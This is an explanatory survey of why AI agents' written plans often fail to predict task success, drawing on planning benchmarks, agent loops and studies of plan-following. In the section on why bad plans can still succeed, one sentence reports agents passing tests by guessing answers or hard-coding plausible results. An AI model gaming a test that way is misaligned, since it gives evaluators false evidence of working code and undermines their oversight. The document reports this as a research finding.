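# The gap between plausible plans and successful execution in AI agents

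## What separates a plan from its execution

An AI agent is a language model that repeatedly takes an action with a tool, such as a web browser or a booking system, and uses the result to choose the next action. Before acting, many agents write a plan that lists the steps to take and their order. Execution means carrying out those steps, in the world or in a test environment. An agent may fail to carry out a plan that an expert would approve, or finish a task after starting from a plan that the same expert would have rejected. This matters when people judge an agent by its plan. Reading a plan usually takes less effort than watching the work, and for a dangerous task it may be the only test that anyone is willing to run.

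*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) gives a sensible plan for choosing a flight: check each flight's times, baggage allowance and airline reviews, apply any discounts or reward programs, then decide on cost and travel time. The agent still has to call the booking system with the right airports, cabin and card, and agents have made mistakes at that step. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) searched the logs of τ-bench, a test in which agents serve the customers of a simulated airline. An agent running on DeepSeek-V3 stated that the return flight would leave from Seattle, then booked a round trip between New York and San Francisco. Another, running on Claude Opus 4.1, charged $2,010 to the wrong payment method for a customer with a budget of $1,000. Kapoor and colleagues discarded this agent design's scores because its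 prompt contained examples from the test, but that leak should have made the bookings easier, so the mistakes are still evidence of poor execution.

Such failures are not rare. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) reports 100 runs of an agent built on the model Qwen3-235B in a newer version of the airline test. The agent acted wrongly in 54 of them: 35 runs had only extra changes to the records, 9 used the right tools with the wrong details, and 10 had both problems. The 9 are the clearest failures of execution. An extra change could come from a bad plan or from a mistake in carrying out a good one, and we can't tell which from the count alone.

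### The agent loop and its parts

Han (2026), in *WebFovea*, describes the loop of an agent that works on live websites from screenshots. One turn goes like this:

1. The model receives the task, a record of its earlier thoughts and actions, and recent screenshots of the page.
2. It writes a short thought and one action, for instance a click at a given point.
3. A program around the model reads that text and turns it into a command.
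4. The program carries out the command on the page.
5. The program checks what changed, reports it to the model and supplies a new screenshot.

The turns repeat until the model submits an answer or runs out of steps. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the same arrangement in OpenAI's coding agent Codex, where the loop connects the user, the model and the tools the model calls.

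The executor is the part of an agent system, or the person, that carries out the plan. In an agent system, it includes the program around the model as well as the model itself. In an early version of Han's agent, the model aimed its clicks correctly to within a few pixels, but every click landed at three-quarters of its intended coordinates. The model saw a shrunken screenshot, and the program applied its coordinates to the full-sized page without rescaling them. Han entered the agent in a competition four times with the same model, and the score rose from 31 to 57 out of 100 as the program improved, though some of the gain may be variation between runs on live sites.

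A plan is also much shorter than its execution. *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (Aghzal, Stein and Yao, 2026) used human-written plans for 104 tasks on live websites. The plans averaged about three subgoals each, and the agent took about seven actions per plan, such as clicks and entries. Choosing those actions takes a little planning too. Here, the plan is what the agent states before it acts, and the small decisions it makes afterwards are part of execution. Changing the plan itself after seeing what happened is replanning. Aghzal and colleagues distinguish local repair, in which the agent keeps what has worked and continues from the last completed subgoal, from global repair, in which it discards the plan and writes another.

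End-to-end success means that the agent completed the whole task correctly, by whatever method. Anthropic points out that an agent may end by saying it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. In the airline test, according to *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), an agent succeeds if and only if the final database matches the expected one.

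This standard gives no credit for a good plan or for coming close. *ClawBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 153 everyday tasks on live websites, such as purchases, reservations and job applications, and blocked the final request so that no real order went through. Agents could take any route to the correct final submission. The best model in that April 2026 test, Claude Sonnet 4.6, passed 33.3% of the tasks, though stronger models have appeared since. For six of the eight models, many of the failed runs had reached the last confirmation step and stopped there, which shows that an agent can do much of a task correctly and still score zero.

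### Why planning used to be the hard part

Older AI research could focus mostly on planning because of how it set up the problem. In classical planning, a person first describes the task in a formal language, commonly the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL). Each action has preconditions, which must hold before it can happen, and effects, which hold afterwards. Booking a seat might require that the seat is free and the customer can pay, and its effect is that the customer has a ticket. A program called a planner then searches for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal, where each action's preconditions hold when its turn comes.

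Finding that sequence can be very hard. With ten possible actions at each of twenty steps, there are 10^20 sequences to consider. Checking a sequence is easy, though, and one that passes is guaranteed to reach the goal if the description is right and each step works as specified.

Daneshi, Patra and colleagues (2026), in *The Curious Case of Planning for Unreliable Agents*, write that most of the planning literature "does not concern itself with execution". They name as exceptions robotics and space exploration, where engineers have long built systems that monitor their own actions and replan. A robot's gripper can miss its target, a kind of failure that cannot happen when a problem exists only as a formal description.

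Language-model agents lack this guarantee for several reasons. Their plans are usually ordinary prose, with no list of preconditions for a program to check. The model may choose a different action when it meets the same situation again. Websites change, and a page may not respond to a click as planned. The agent can also receive wrong information about the result of an action. Han's program once reported that a successful click had no effect, and the model abandoned an action that had worked. Sinha and colleagues write that language models "do not come with correctness guarantees". They expect mistakes over long tasks even when planning and knowledge are perfect because, if errors are independent, an agent that completes each step with probability p completes t steps in a row with probability p^t.

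Daneshi and colleagues built a system in which a classical planner, Fast Downward, wrote a travel plan and agents running on the model Gemma4-31B made the bookings. The plan was therefore valid under its formal description before the agents started booking. The agents could still fail to book anything or invent a booking, in which case the system tried again. They could also complete a booking that broke the plan, by choosing a different item from the one it named or by creating a scheduling conflict, such as a taxi that reached the hotel at 7 p.m. for a 3 p.m. check-in. For those errors, the system updated its formal description and called the planner again. Some departures from the plan had a good reason, because the agents knew the traveller's budget and the formal description did not include it. The paper is a demonstration and reports no success rates, so it does not show how often each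 kind of failure occurs.

Language models have not mastered planning either. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) tested four models on problems that took 2 to 30 actions to solve. The models ignored preconditions and missed the goal in most cases. The paper advises designers to add a validator, a program that blocks any action whose preconditions do not hold. A validator restores part of the old guarantee wherever someone can write the preconditions down, but it would not have corrected Han's misplaced clicks.

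### Splitting success into two parts

Call a plan sound if carrying out its steps correctly would finish the task. The chance of end-to-end success then splits into two routes:

P(success) = P(sound plan) × P(success given a sound plan) + P(unsound plan) × P(success given an unsound plan)

For any agent and any set of tasks, the success rate can be calculated from how often the agent writes a sound plan and how often it finishes tasks with and without one. As a hypothetical example, suppose an agent writes a sound plan for 80% of its tasks, finishes half of those, and finishes a tenth of the rest. Its success rate is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.42.

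| Invented case | Sound plans | Success given a sound plan | Success given an unsound plan | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.42 |
| Better planning | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.46 |
| Better execution | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.58 |
| Better execution, smaller gain | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.50 |

The comparison slightly favors execution, because the third row adds 0.2 and the second adds only 0.1. With equal gains of 0.1, better execution still raises the success rate by 8 percentage points, twice the 4 points from better planning. An extra sound plan raises the chance of success on a task only from 0.1 to 0.5, while better execution helps on the 80% of tasks that already have a sound plan. Even with perfect planning, this agent's success rate would be only 0.5.

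The conclusion reverses for an agent that writes sound plans only 30% of the time but finishes 90% of the tasks for which it has one. That agent would gain far more from better planning than from better execution. The formula can't show which kind of agent exists in practice, so this has to be measured.

The formula does show the most that a plan's soundness can tell a reader about the result. If someone could sort this agent's plans perfectly into sound and unsound, the sound ones would succeed 50% of the time and the unsound ones 10%, a difference of 40 points. If the two rates were equal, knowing whether a plan was sound would not help predict the result. Real judgments of plans, whether they come from a program, an expert or another model, contain errors, which tend to shrink the difference.

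The formula's terms are not independent, since a harder task is likely to lower all of them at once. Success given a sound plan also includes cases where the agent succeeded without following the plan. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) gave agents' own plans to a general-purpose executor that was free to ignore them. On three of their four benchmarks, fewer than half of the runs carried out the declared steps in the declared order. They point out that final success alone does not show whether an agent chose a poor plan or strayed from a good one.

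### Why a bad plan can still succeed

The last term would be zero if agents carried out their plans blindly, but they get feedback, so they can notice that something is wrong and do something else. For example, an agent whose plan has the return flight leaving from San Francisco might open the customer's record, see Seattle and search again. *Building Browser Agents* (2025) describes the same kind of recovery within a single step. When a website's custom dropdown menu doesn't respond to the agent's standard tool for choosing an option, the system returns an error message with a fresh view of the page, and the agent can instead click the menu open and pick the option.

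Some evidence suggests that such recoveries matter, although none of it measures the last term directly. On CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce the results of research papers from their code, Kapoor and colleagues looked for runs in which the agent first failed to find a file and then found it with a revised search. Those runs succeeded 29% of the time, compared with 10% for the others. This is a correlation, and recovering from a failed step is not quite the same as recovering from an unsound plan.

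Oota and colleagues tested an agent running on DeepSeek-V4 in ALFWorld, a simulation of household tasks. Without a written plan, the agent finished 44% of the tasks by reacting to what it saw. Giving it a written plan raised that to 48%. An agent that can get so far without a plan has a fair chance of succeeding despite a bad one, provided it abandons that plan. Kapoor and colleagues found that some agents succeeded for less creditable reasons, by guessing answers or hard-coding plausible results to pass a test.

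The invented measurements still need to be replaced with real ones. The open questions are whether and how strongly plan quality predicts success, whether the gap between planning and finished work has changed as models have improved, and whether judging a dangerous task by a written plan, when that is the only evidence, overstates or understates the danger.

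## How plans are scored without being carried out

A planning benchmark scores a written plan without anyone carrying it out. This plan score can come from four kinds of test. A program can simulate the plan in a formal model of the task, a script can check it against a list of rules, a marker can compare it with a plan that a person wrote, or a judge can assess it. The judge can be an expert or an LLM judge, which is a language model that marks another model's output against written criteria.

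### Simulating the plan in a formal model

Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues (2022), in *PlanBench*, built a benchmark from the kinds of problems that classical planners solve in competitions. One of its domains is Blocksworld, in which a single hand moves colored blocks around a table. The simulator needs a PDDL description of the possible actions, the starting state and the goal. In PDDL, picking up a block looks like this:

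```
(:action pick-up
  :parameters (?ob)
  :precondition (and (clear ?ob) (on-table ?ob) (arm-empty))
  :effect (and (holding ?ob) (not (clear ?ob))
               (not (on-table ?ob)) (not (arm-empty))))
```

The hand can pick up a block only if the hand is empty and the block is on the table with nothing on top of it. Afterwards, the hand holds the block and those three facts are no longer true.

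Templates turn each problem into English for the language model, and a parser turns the model's answer back into PDDL. A validator called VAL then starts from the facts that are true at the beginning and takes the actions in order. If s is the set of true facts before an action a, the set afterwards is

s′ = (s − del(a)) ∪ add(a), provided that pre(a) ⊆ s

For an action a, pre(a) is its preconditions, del(a) is the facts it makes false and add(a) is the facts it makes true. A plan is valid if each action's preconditions hold when it is applied and the final set of facts contains the goal.

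In one PlanBench problem, a yellow block sits on an orange one and a red block sits on a blue one. The goal is to have orange on red. This four-step plan is valid:

| Step | Action | What must be true first | What is true afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unstack yellow from orange | Yellow is on orange and clear; hand is empty | Hand holds yellow; orange is clear |
| 2 | Put down yellow | Hand holds yellow | Yellow is on the table; hand is empty |
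| 3 | Pick up orange | Orange is clear and on the table; hand is empty | Hand holds orange |
| 4 | Stack orange on red | Hand holds orange; red is clear | Orange is on red, which is the goal |

Without its second step, the plan is to take yellow off orange, pick up orange, and stack orange on red. Many readers would accept this plan, but VAL rejects it at "pick up orange" because that action requires an empty hand, and the hand is still holding yellow.

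When Valmeekam and colleagues gave this problem to GPT-4, it wrote a valid six-step plan that needlessly took red off blue before stacking orange on red. The plan passed because VAL accepts any plan that reaches the goal. It would fail a separate PlanBench test that accepts only optimal plans.

VAL applies the description exactly but does not check whether the description is correct. If the description omits that a block is too heavy to lift, VAL will accept a plan that lifts it. Writing the description is also much harder for a job application than for blocks and parcels. PlanBench marks an answer wrong when the parser can't find a plan in it, so a formatting problem counts the same as a planning mistake.

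### How much of an invalid plan can run

A verdict of "invalid" covers both a plan with one slip near the end and a plan that fails immediately. In *How Far Are LLMs from Symbolic Planners?*, Armony, Meroño-Peñuela and Canal (2025) measured how far each plan gets before it breaks a rule. The three-step plan above would score 1/3, since only its first action can run. They tested eight models with four prompt styles on five sets of 100 problems. The models' plans averaged 3.55 executable actions, while the optimal plans averaged 9.47 actions. Of the invalid plans, 58.3% broke a rule at the first action.

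The paper dates from 2025, but these figures come from a later version, for which the researchers ran the models between June and September 2026. The average combines results from very different models. For Claude Opus 4.8, 54% of the plans were valid, compared with 5% for the small open model Qwen3 8B. The researchers also discarded 5,479 of the 16,000 expected plans because the model gave no answer, ran out of time or wrote something the parser could not read. The 3.55 therefore describes that group of models and prompts, and is a poor guide to what the best models can do.

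A plan can also run to the end without reaching its goal. In the Satellite domain, 97% of GPT 6 Sol's plans were fully executable, meaning they broke no rule, but only 39% reached the goal. Claude Opus 4.8 reached the goal just as often, although only 74% of its plans were fully executable. Counting executable actions gives more detail about failures, but it doesn't measure progress toward the goal.

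### Checking the plan against stated constraints

People can write down rules that a good holiday itinerary must obey, even though nobody has a complete formal model of a holiday. *TravelPlanner* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) contains 1,225 requests for trips of three, five or seven days. The agent searches a fixed database of flights, restaurants, attractions and places to stay, then writes an itinerary. GPT-4-Turbo converts the itinerary into a structured form, and scripts check it.

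Xie and colleagues call eight of the rules common sense. For example, every item must exist in the database, each day's activities must be in that day's city, and no restaurant may appear twice. Another five come from the traveler: budget, room rules, room type, cuisine and transport. Each request includes one to three of these.

The score depends heavily on whether one counts the checks passed or the plans that pass every check. When GPT-4-Turbo had all the necessary information in its prompt, it passed 80.6% of the commonsense checks, but only 15.2% of its plans passed all eight. That is close to the 18% expected if it passed each check independently at the same rate (0.806^8 ≈ 0.18). Only 4.4% of plans also met all the traveler's demands. The strict count is closer to what a traveler needs, because one night without a room can spoil a trip, but it also rejects a plan that returns to a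 good restaurant. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of common sense rests on their own consensus.

The scripts check only what someone has made into a rule, and none of the 13 rules covers opening hours or how tiring a day would be. *Trip+* (2026) tries to fill part of that gap. After the rule checks, a language model plays a particular traveler, goes through the itinerary minute by minute and scores such things as fatigue, rushed timing and exposure to bad weather. That covers more of what matters to a traveler, but it reintroduces a model's judgment into the score. *TREK* (2026) instead uses only fixed rules, arguing that LLM judges "cannot certify that a plan is executable", though its rules can certify a plan only against its own database.

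### Comparing the plan with a reference

*NATURAL PLAN* (Zheng, Mishra and colleagues, 2024) tests models on planning trips, meeting friends around a city and scheduling work meetings. The prompt contains the flight connections, travel times or calendars, so the model needs no tools. For the trip and calendar tasks, the researchers added constraints intended to leave only one correct answer. A program extracts the dates, places and times from the model's answer, and every one must match the answer key.

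Exact matching against an answer key is easy and consistent, but it rejects valid plans when the key is not the only good answer. In one of the paper's examples, the task is to schedule a half-hour meeting on Monday between Harold, who is free all day, and Patrick, who has several appointments. The key gives 9:30 to 10:00. They could also meet at 10:00, 12:00, 13:30, 14:30 or 16:30, and the task as printed doesn't require the earliest time, so an exact match would mark five workable answers wrong.

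La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents*, found the same fault in other calendar problems and a different one in the trip-planning problems. The answer key counts a travel day as a day in both cities. In one example, stays of five, five and six days add up to 16 but fit into a 14-day trip because two travel days count twice. GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini count a travel day only for the city of departure, and lose marks for it. This difference in counting may also explain why GPT-5.4 scored 5.3% on these trips while Gemini-3-flash scored 98.4%. A careful planner could work out the intended convention from the totals, so the fault isn't entirely in the key, but such a large gap probably has little to do with skill at planning trips.

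Looser comparisons allow for differences in wording. Aghzal and colleagues used two decision trees to compare model plans with the human-written plans for their web tasks. With the first tree, the marker looks for each human step in the model's plan and records any that are missing. With the second, the marker decides whether each of the model's steps is relevant to the human plan. A good plan that takes a different route from the human one can still look incomplete.

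A plan can also earn credit for similarity when its first action is impossible. Armony and colleagues compared plans with planner-generated references, and they give an example from the model Gemma 4 26B. Block c was on block a, but the model's plan began by picking up c as if it were on the table. VAL rejected the plan at that action, so the executable share was zero. The plan still scored 0.40 out of 1 for similarity because several of its actions resembled those in the reference.

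### Asking an expert or an LLM judge

A judge can score a plan when there is no formal model, rule list or reference to compare it with. Oota and colleagues gave an LLM judge the user's goal, the available tools and the initial plan. They used a different model as the judge so that no model scored its own work. They told the judge to ignore the agent's actions, errors and final answer, and to score the plan as a strategy at the time it was written. Ignoring the execution keeps luck in execution out of the plan's score, but it also means the judge can't discover that a tool doesn't work as described.

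A human expert may notice a problem that no rule covers, but expert marking is slow, so researchers often check that an LLM judge agrees with people and then use it to score the remaining plans. *AdaPlanBench* (2026) averaged the scores of three LLM judges, and more than 80% of the averages were within one point of the human score. The three judges also gave similar scores to one another, but that is weaker evidence because models can miss the same problems. Judges do better with a reference answer. In *Agent Planning Benchmark* (2026), agreement with human markers fell from 92% to 81% without one.

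Judges also differ in which mistakes they make. *Plan Verification for LLM-Based Embodied Task Completion Agents* (2025) tested four models at finding errors in plans for household tasks. When DeepSeek-R1 reported an error, it was right 98% to 100% of the time, but it found only 62% to 68% of the errors. Its objection is therefore strong evidence against a plan, but its approval is much weaker evidence that a plan is sound, because a plan with a single error has about a one in three chance of passing. GPT o4-mini found 85% to 90% of the errors but raised more false alarms.

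The same judge can also give the same answers different scores. When La Malfa and colleagues had GPT-5-mini mark one set of GPT-5.4's answers three times, the measured success rate varied by 6.8 percentage points on average across seven tasks, and by 12 points in the worst case. They also warn that a judge may not be able to tell a correct plan from a wrong one unless it is better at the task than the model it marks.

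### Can language models plan without a checker?

That worry is central to *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024), which distinguishes knowledge about planning from the ability to assemble a plan. A model trained on accounts of many weddings can list what a wedding needs, but an executable plan must also handle steps that interfere with each other, as when the hand is still holding the yellow block. Kambhampati and colleagues argue that language models mostly retrieve and adapt plans from their training data, and that the results "may look reasonable to the lay user" but go wrong during execution.

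Their evidence includes Mystery Blocksworld, which keeps the rules of Blocksworld but gives the actions misleading names such as "attack" and "feast". A classical planner solves both versions equally well, but GPT-4's share of valid plans fell from 34.3% on Blocksworld to 4.3% on Mystery Blocksworld.

They also argue that a model can't fix its plans by checking its own work. In PlanBench, GPT-4 verified plans correctly in 352 of 600 cases, where a correct answer about a bad plan had to include what was wrong with it. In graph coloring, a puzzle in which connected points need different colors, self-criticism made GPT-4's results worse. It failed to recognize some of its correct answers and replaced them with wrong ones.

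In the proposed LLM-Modulo system, a language model suggests a plan and other programs, called critics, check it. Hard critics, such as VAL or a budget calculator, test correctness. Soft critics assess qualities such as style, and can be language models. A controller collects the objections into a new prompt, and the model tries again until every hard critic accepts the plan. An accepted plan is correct by the standards of those critics, but the model may never suggest one that passes. With VAL as the critic, the success rate in Blocksworld rose to 82% within 15 rounds. In Mystery Blocksworld it reached only about 10%, because the model rarely produced a promising plan.

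One early reply was that models could plan better than these tests showed. *Exploring and Benchmarking the Planning Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2024) accepts that models often struggle unaided, but reports interventions that significantly improved their plans. A verifier checked the plans written in PDDL. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025) makes a stronger claim, as its title states. La Malfa and colleagues found that Gemini-3-flash alone solved about 97% of problems in four PlanBench domains, including Mystery Blocksworld, and that adding a planner made almost no difference. In the same domains, GPT-5.4 solved 7% to 49% of problems alone and 90% to 100% with a planner.

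An LLM judge produced these scores by comparing each answer with a reference, so they are less reliable than verdicts from VAL. Even so, a result near 97% is hard to reconcile with the claim that language models cannot plan at all. Part of the original argument was that a model spends the same time on every word it writes, however hard the question is, but this is less convincing now that models write long reasoning before they answer. The argument for using a checker holds up better. Users of a model that is right 97% of the time still cannot tell which plans are the other 3%, and GPT-5.4's results show that a checker can help a lot even with a recent model.

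### Valid, plausible and workable

A plan that is "valid in the formal model" has the conditional guarantee of classical planning, which is that it reaches the goal if the world matches the description. A plan that "looks plausible to a judge" has a reader's favorable opinion. The three-step block plan looks plausible but is invalid. "Feast d from c, succumb d, attack c, overcome c from a" sounds like nonsense, but it is a valid plan in Mystery Blocksworld. It is the four-step plan from the table with the blocks and actions renamed.

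Neither TravelPlanner nor PlanBench tests what happens when someone carries out a plan. TravelPlanner's database is a fixed copy of data from 2022, so an itinerary can pass every check yet depend on a flight that no longer exists. Valmeekam and colleagues warn that a good PlanBench score does not guarantee "correct or safe plans" outside the benchmark.

The result also depends on who or what carries out the plan. A person given the invalid three-step plan will probably put the yellow block down without thinking about it and finish the task. A robot arm that follows the plan literally will reach for the orange block while still holding the yellow one.

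## Whether a better plan score means a better result

If plan scores predict results, an agent should finish more of the tasks for which it wrote high-scoring plans. Oota and colleagues tested this in September 2026 by scoring each plan and then carrying it out, and found almost no relationship between plan score and task completion. In *Agent Planning Benchmark*, published in June 2026, models revised their plans before agents executed them. The revised plans improved results, but by much less than the rise in their scores would suggest.

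### Plan scores and finished household tasks

Oota and colleagues tested three open models: DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B. None of them is among the strongest of 2026. The tasks came from four benchmarks: 134 household tasks in the ALFWorld simulation, 1,341 website tasks in Mind2Web, 204 more in WebArena, and 500 in SWE-bench Verified, where the agent has to fix a reported problem in a real software project. Each model worked under three conditions:

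1. With no plan, the model chose one action at a time in an ordinary agent loop.
2. With a plan as context, the model wrote a plan and then worked in the same loop with the plan in its prompt. Nothing forced it to follow the plan.
3. With an enforced plan, a program around the model controlled the order of the work to match the kind of plan.

The enforced condition had four versions. A Predefined plan is a list of steps that the agent never revises. With a Sequential plan, the agent can revise the remaining steps after each one. A Hierarchical plan divides the task into subgoals and assigns them to separate workers. In Search, the model writes several plans, the agent tries each one from a fresh start, and a judge picks the best run. For example, one Search plan for heating a tomato has a route that starts at the fridge and another that starts at the countertop.

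For ALFWorld, Gemma-4-26B scored the other two models' plans from 0 to 3. The rubric was adapted from *What Is Your Agent's GPA?* (2025), which presents a framework for checking whether an agent's goal, plan and actions fit together. A plan gets 3 if it is well structured, feasible and efficient, and 1 if it has gaps that could stop the agent from finishing.

The table gives the average plan score, the share of tasks finished, and the correlation between plan score and success across tasks, which Oota and colleagues calculated separately for two runs. A correlation of 1 would mean a perfect linear relationship in which success rose with the plan score, and 0 would mean no linear relationship.

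| Way of working | DeepSeek-V4: score | Success | Correlations | Qwen3.6: score | Success | Correlations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan as context | 2.84 | 0.48 | −0.017, −0.029 | 2.76 | 0.54 | +0.104, −0.045 |
| Predefined | 2.75 | 0.55 | −0.031, −0.005 | 2.44 | 0.56 | +0.045, +0.095 |
| Sequential | 2.84 | 0.64 | −0.025, −0.061 | 2.66 | 0.68 | +0.090, −0.040 |
| Hierarchical | 2.72 | 0.85 | −0.060, −0.035 | 2.82 | 0.74 | +0.140, −0.031 |
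| Search | 2.53 | 0.91 | +0.026, +0.146 | 1.94 | 0.79 | +0.158, +0.181 |

The largest of the 20 correlations is 0.181, so the plan score accounts for about 3% of the variation in success. Eleven of the 20 are negative, and the average is 0.03. With 134 tasks, chance produces a correlation beyond 0.17 in either direction about one time in twenty, so one such result among 20 is roughly what chance would give.

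The invented agent succeeded with 50% of its sound plans and 10% of its unsound ones. For comparison, if a perfect judge labeled each of its plans sound or unsound, the correlation between soundness and success would be about 0.32.

Average plan scores are no better a guide to success. For both models, Search plans had the lowest scores and the highest success rate. DeepSeek-V4 finished 91% of tasks with Search plans, which scored 2.53, and 64% with Sequential plans, which scored 2.84. When it had plans only as context, they also scored 2.84, but it finished 48% of tasks.

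### How often agents keep to their plans

One possible explanation is that the agents did not follow the plans the judge had scored. Oota and colleagues checked this for the second condition, where the plan was only context. A program tried to match each planned step to something the agent did. It counted a plan as followed if every step it could check appeared in the planned order, even with extra actions in between.

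| Benchmark | Model | All plans | Up to 3 steps | 4–5 steps | 6–7 steps | 8–10 steps | More than 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | DeepSeek-V4 | 27.4% | 53.3% | 36.7% | 21.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ALFWorld | Qwen3.6 | 23.7% | 66.7% | 36.5% | 9.5% | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| ALFWorld | Gemma-4 | 21.5% | 91.7% | 49.6% | 4.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Mind2Web | DeepSeek-V4 | 44.6% | 73.3% | 39.2% | 31.2% | 10.0% | 5.9% |
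| Mind2Web | Qwen3.6 | 36.1% | 62.4% | 31.5% | 17.9% | 8.6% | 4.2% |
| Mind2Web | Gemma-4 | 28.2% | 70.1% | 24.8% | 13.4% | 12.7% | 11.3% |
| SWE-bench | DeepSeek-V4 | 25.4% | 33.4% | 25.6% | 15.5% | 21.2% | 0.0% |
| SWE-bench | Qwen3.6 | 23.5% | 47.9% | 22.3% | 13.6% | 5.9% | 3.6% |
| SWE-bench | Gemma-4 | 12.1% | 33.3% | 13.3% | 4.1% | 5.6% | 0.0% |
| WebArena | DeepSeek-V4 | 67.9% | 84.5% | 68.7% | 64.1% | 45.0% | 24.7% |
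| WebArena | Qwen3.6 | 42.2% | 65.9% | 59.1% | 39.7% | 18.4% | 5.4% |
| WebArena | Gemma-4 | 61.4% | 76.1% | 65.9% | 53.9% | 52.3% | 32.5% |

These figures come from the paper's results table, which does not always match its text. The text gives a range of 22% to 45% for the first three benchmarks, but the table includes values as low as 12%. Several of the zeros are based on very few plans. Still, the share of plans kept clearly falls as plans get longer. On ALFWorld, the agents kept 37% to 50% of plans with four or five steps, but only 5% to 21% of those with six or seven.

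An agent is sometimes right to depart from its plan. In one example, the agent planned to move a pillow to the sofa and then look for a second pillow. It found both on the same armchair, so it didn't need to look again. People also find it hard to judge whether an agent kept to its plan. Two annotators judged 100 ALFWorld runs and agreed on 71. Their kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.35. The program agreed with each annotator about as well as the annotators agreed with each other, so the exact percentages in the table deserve little weight.

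An agent that keeps to a plan may be doing what it would have done without one. *From Plan to Action* (2026), a large study of programming agents, found that agents without a plan follow their own problem-solving strategy, which partly overlaps with the standard plan given to others.

### When a program enforces the plan

Putting a plan in the prompt made little difference to success, raising the success rate in six of the 12 pairs of model and benchmark and lowering it in the other six. Enforcing the plan helped much more. On ALFWorld, DeepSeek-V4's success rate rose from 0.48 with the plan in the prompt to 0.92 with enforced Search. On SWE-bench Verified, it rose from 0.36 to 0.44 with enforced Hierarchical plans. Enforcement helped most on longer tasks.

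Those two gains come from using whichever of the four kinds of plan worked best on each benchmark. When DeepSeek-V4 chose the kind of plan for each task itself, it reached 0.72 on ALFWorld and 0.42 on SWE-bench. Oota and colleagues compared the models' choices with a random reshuffling of the same choices across tasks and found no reliable difference. The models chose some kinds of plan more often than others, but they showed no reliable ability to pick the kind that suited a particular task.

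Enforcing the plans did not strengthen the correlations, which suggests that straying from the plan was not the only reason they were weak. The Predefined plans are the best test because the agent could not revise them, so it tried to carry out the same plan that the judge scored. DeepSeek-V4's correlations there were −0.031 and −0.005. The agent completed every step in only 59% of those runs, but the correlations were also close to zero for the Sequential agents, which completed all their steps on every ALFWorld task, some of them after revision.

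Even the number of plan steps an agent completed was a poor predictor of whether it finished the task. On SWE-bench, DeepSeek-V4's Hierarchical plans averaged 13.7 steps, and the agent completed an average of only 2.0 steps within its budget. It still fixed 44% of the problems with these plans, more than with any other kind.

Part of the explanation may be that a household plan leaves out what matters most, the location of the objects, which the model often does not know when it writes the plan. "Go to the countertop, take the mug" is a sensible plan whether or not the mug is there. A Search plan with one route for the fridge and another for the countertop allows for this uncertainty, but a judge following the rubric deducts marks for unnecessary steps and may count the second route as one.

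### How much weight the weak correlation can bear

Most of the plan scores are close to the maximum of 3, which limits how strongly they can correlate with success. DeepSeek-V4's Sequential plans averaged 2.84. If each scored either 2 or 3, then 84% scored 3. With a success rate of 64%, the correlation could be no higher than about 0.58, even if every plan that scored 2 failed. The correlations in the table, −0.025 and −0.061, are far below that limit. Qwen3.6's Search plans averaged only 1.94, which left more room for differences, and they had the two highest correlations, 0.158 and 0.181. A test with more variation in plan quality might therefore find a stronger relationship, though these two correlations are still weak.

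The scores also came from a single, fairly small judge model, Gemma-4-26B, and a stronger judge might find flaws it missed. The human check described above covered whether agents kept to their plans, not how good the plans were. The correlations come from ALFWorld alone, where the tasks are short and most of the difficulty is in finding things. A plan for software work can contain a wrong theory about the cause of a bug, so a careful reader might learn more from it.

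Search also had an unfair advantage over the other kinds of plan. With Search, DeepSeek-V4 tried an average of 3.3 plans per ALFWorld task, and a judge picked the best run. Oota and colleagues tested how much the extra attempts mattered by running the agent without a plan three times per task and letting the same kind of judge choose. Success rose from 0.44 to 0.53, well short of Search's 0.92. Extra attempts alone therefore do not account for Search's success, but the Sequential agent never got three attempts, so its comparison with Search remains uneven.

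The comparison with Hierarchical plans avoids that problem because both kinds had one attempt. DeepSeek-V4's Hierarchical plans scored lower than its Sequential ones (2.72 against 2.84) but succeeded more often (0.85 against 0.64). For Qwen3.6, however, both score and success rise from Predefined to Sequential to Hierarchical plans, the three enforced kinds with a single attempt. Excluding Search plans, the evidence that better-scoring kinds of plan succeed less often is therefore mixed. The weak correlations between tasks are more reliable evidence, since they compare plans of the same kind.

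The experiment with three attempts also suggests that a record of the work is more informative than a plan. The judge read summaries of the three runs and chose one without knowing which had succeeded. Its choices raised DeepSeek-V4's success rate from 0.44 to 0.53 and Qwen3.6's from 0.54 to 0.66. Perfect choices would have raised them to 0.60 and 0.76, so the judge achieved more than half of the possible gain for each model.

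### What the Agent Planning Benchmark measures

*Agent Planning Benchmark* covers a wider range of work, with 4,209 cases in 22 areas such as financial modeling, event planning and software development. Some cases include images or video. In 1,109 cases, the model writes a whole plan before it starts, with a list of the tools it will use. In another 900, it is given a partly finished task, including what each tool returned, and predicts the next one, two or three actions. The remaining cases include irrelevant tools, a broken tool or an impossible task.

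Gemini 3 Pro judges each answer in three ways. It decides whether the plan is correct, gives it a grade from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2, and records which of six types of error it contains:

- misunderstanding the goal
- stopping too early or leaving out part of the task
- breaking a stated constraint
- faulty logic, such as using a result before it exists
- misusing a tool
- inventing a tool or a fact

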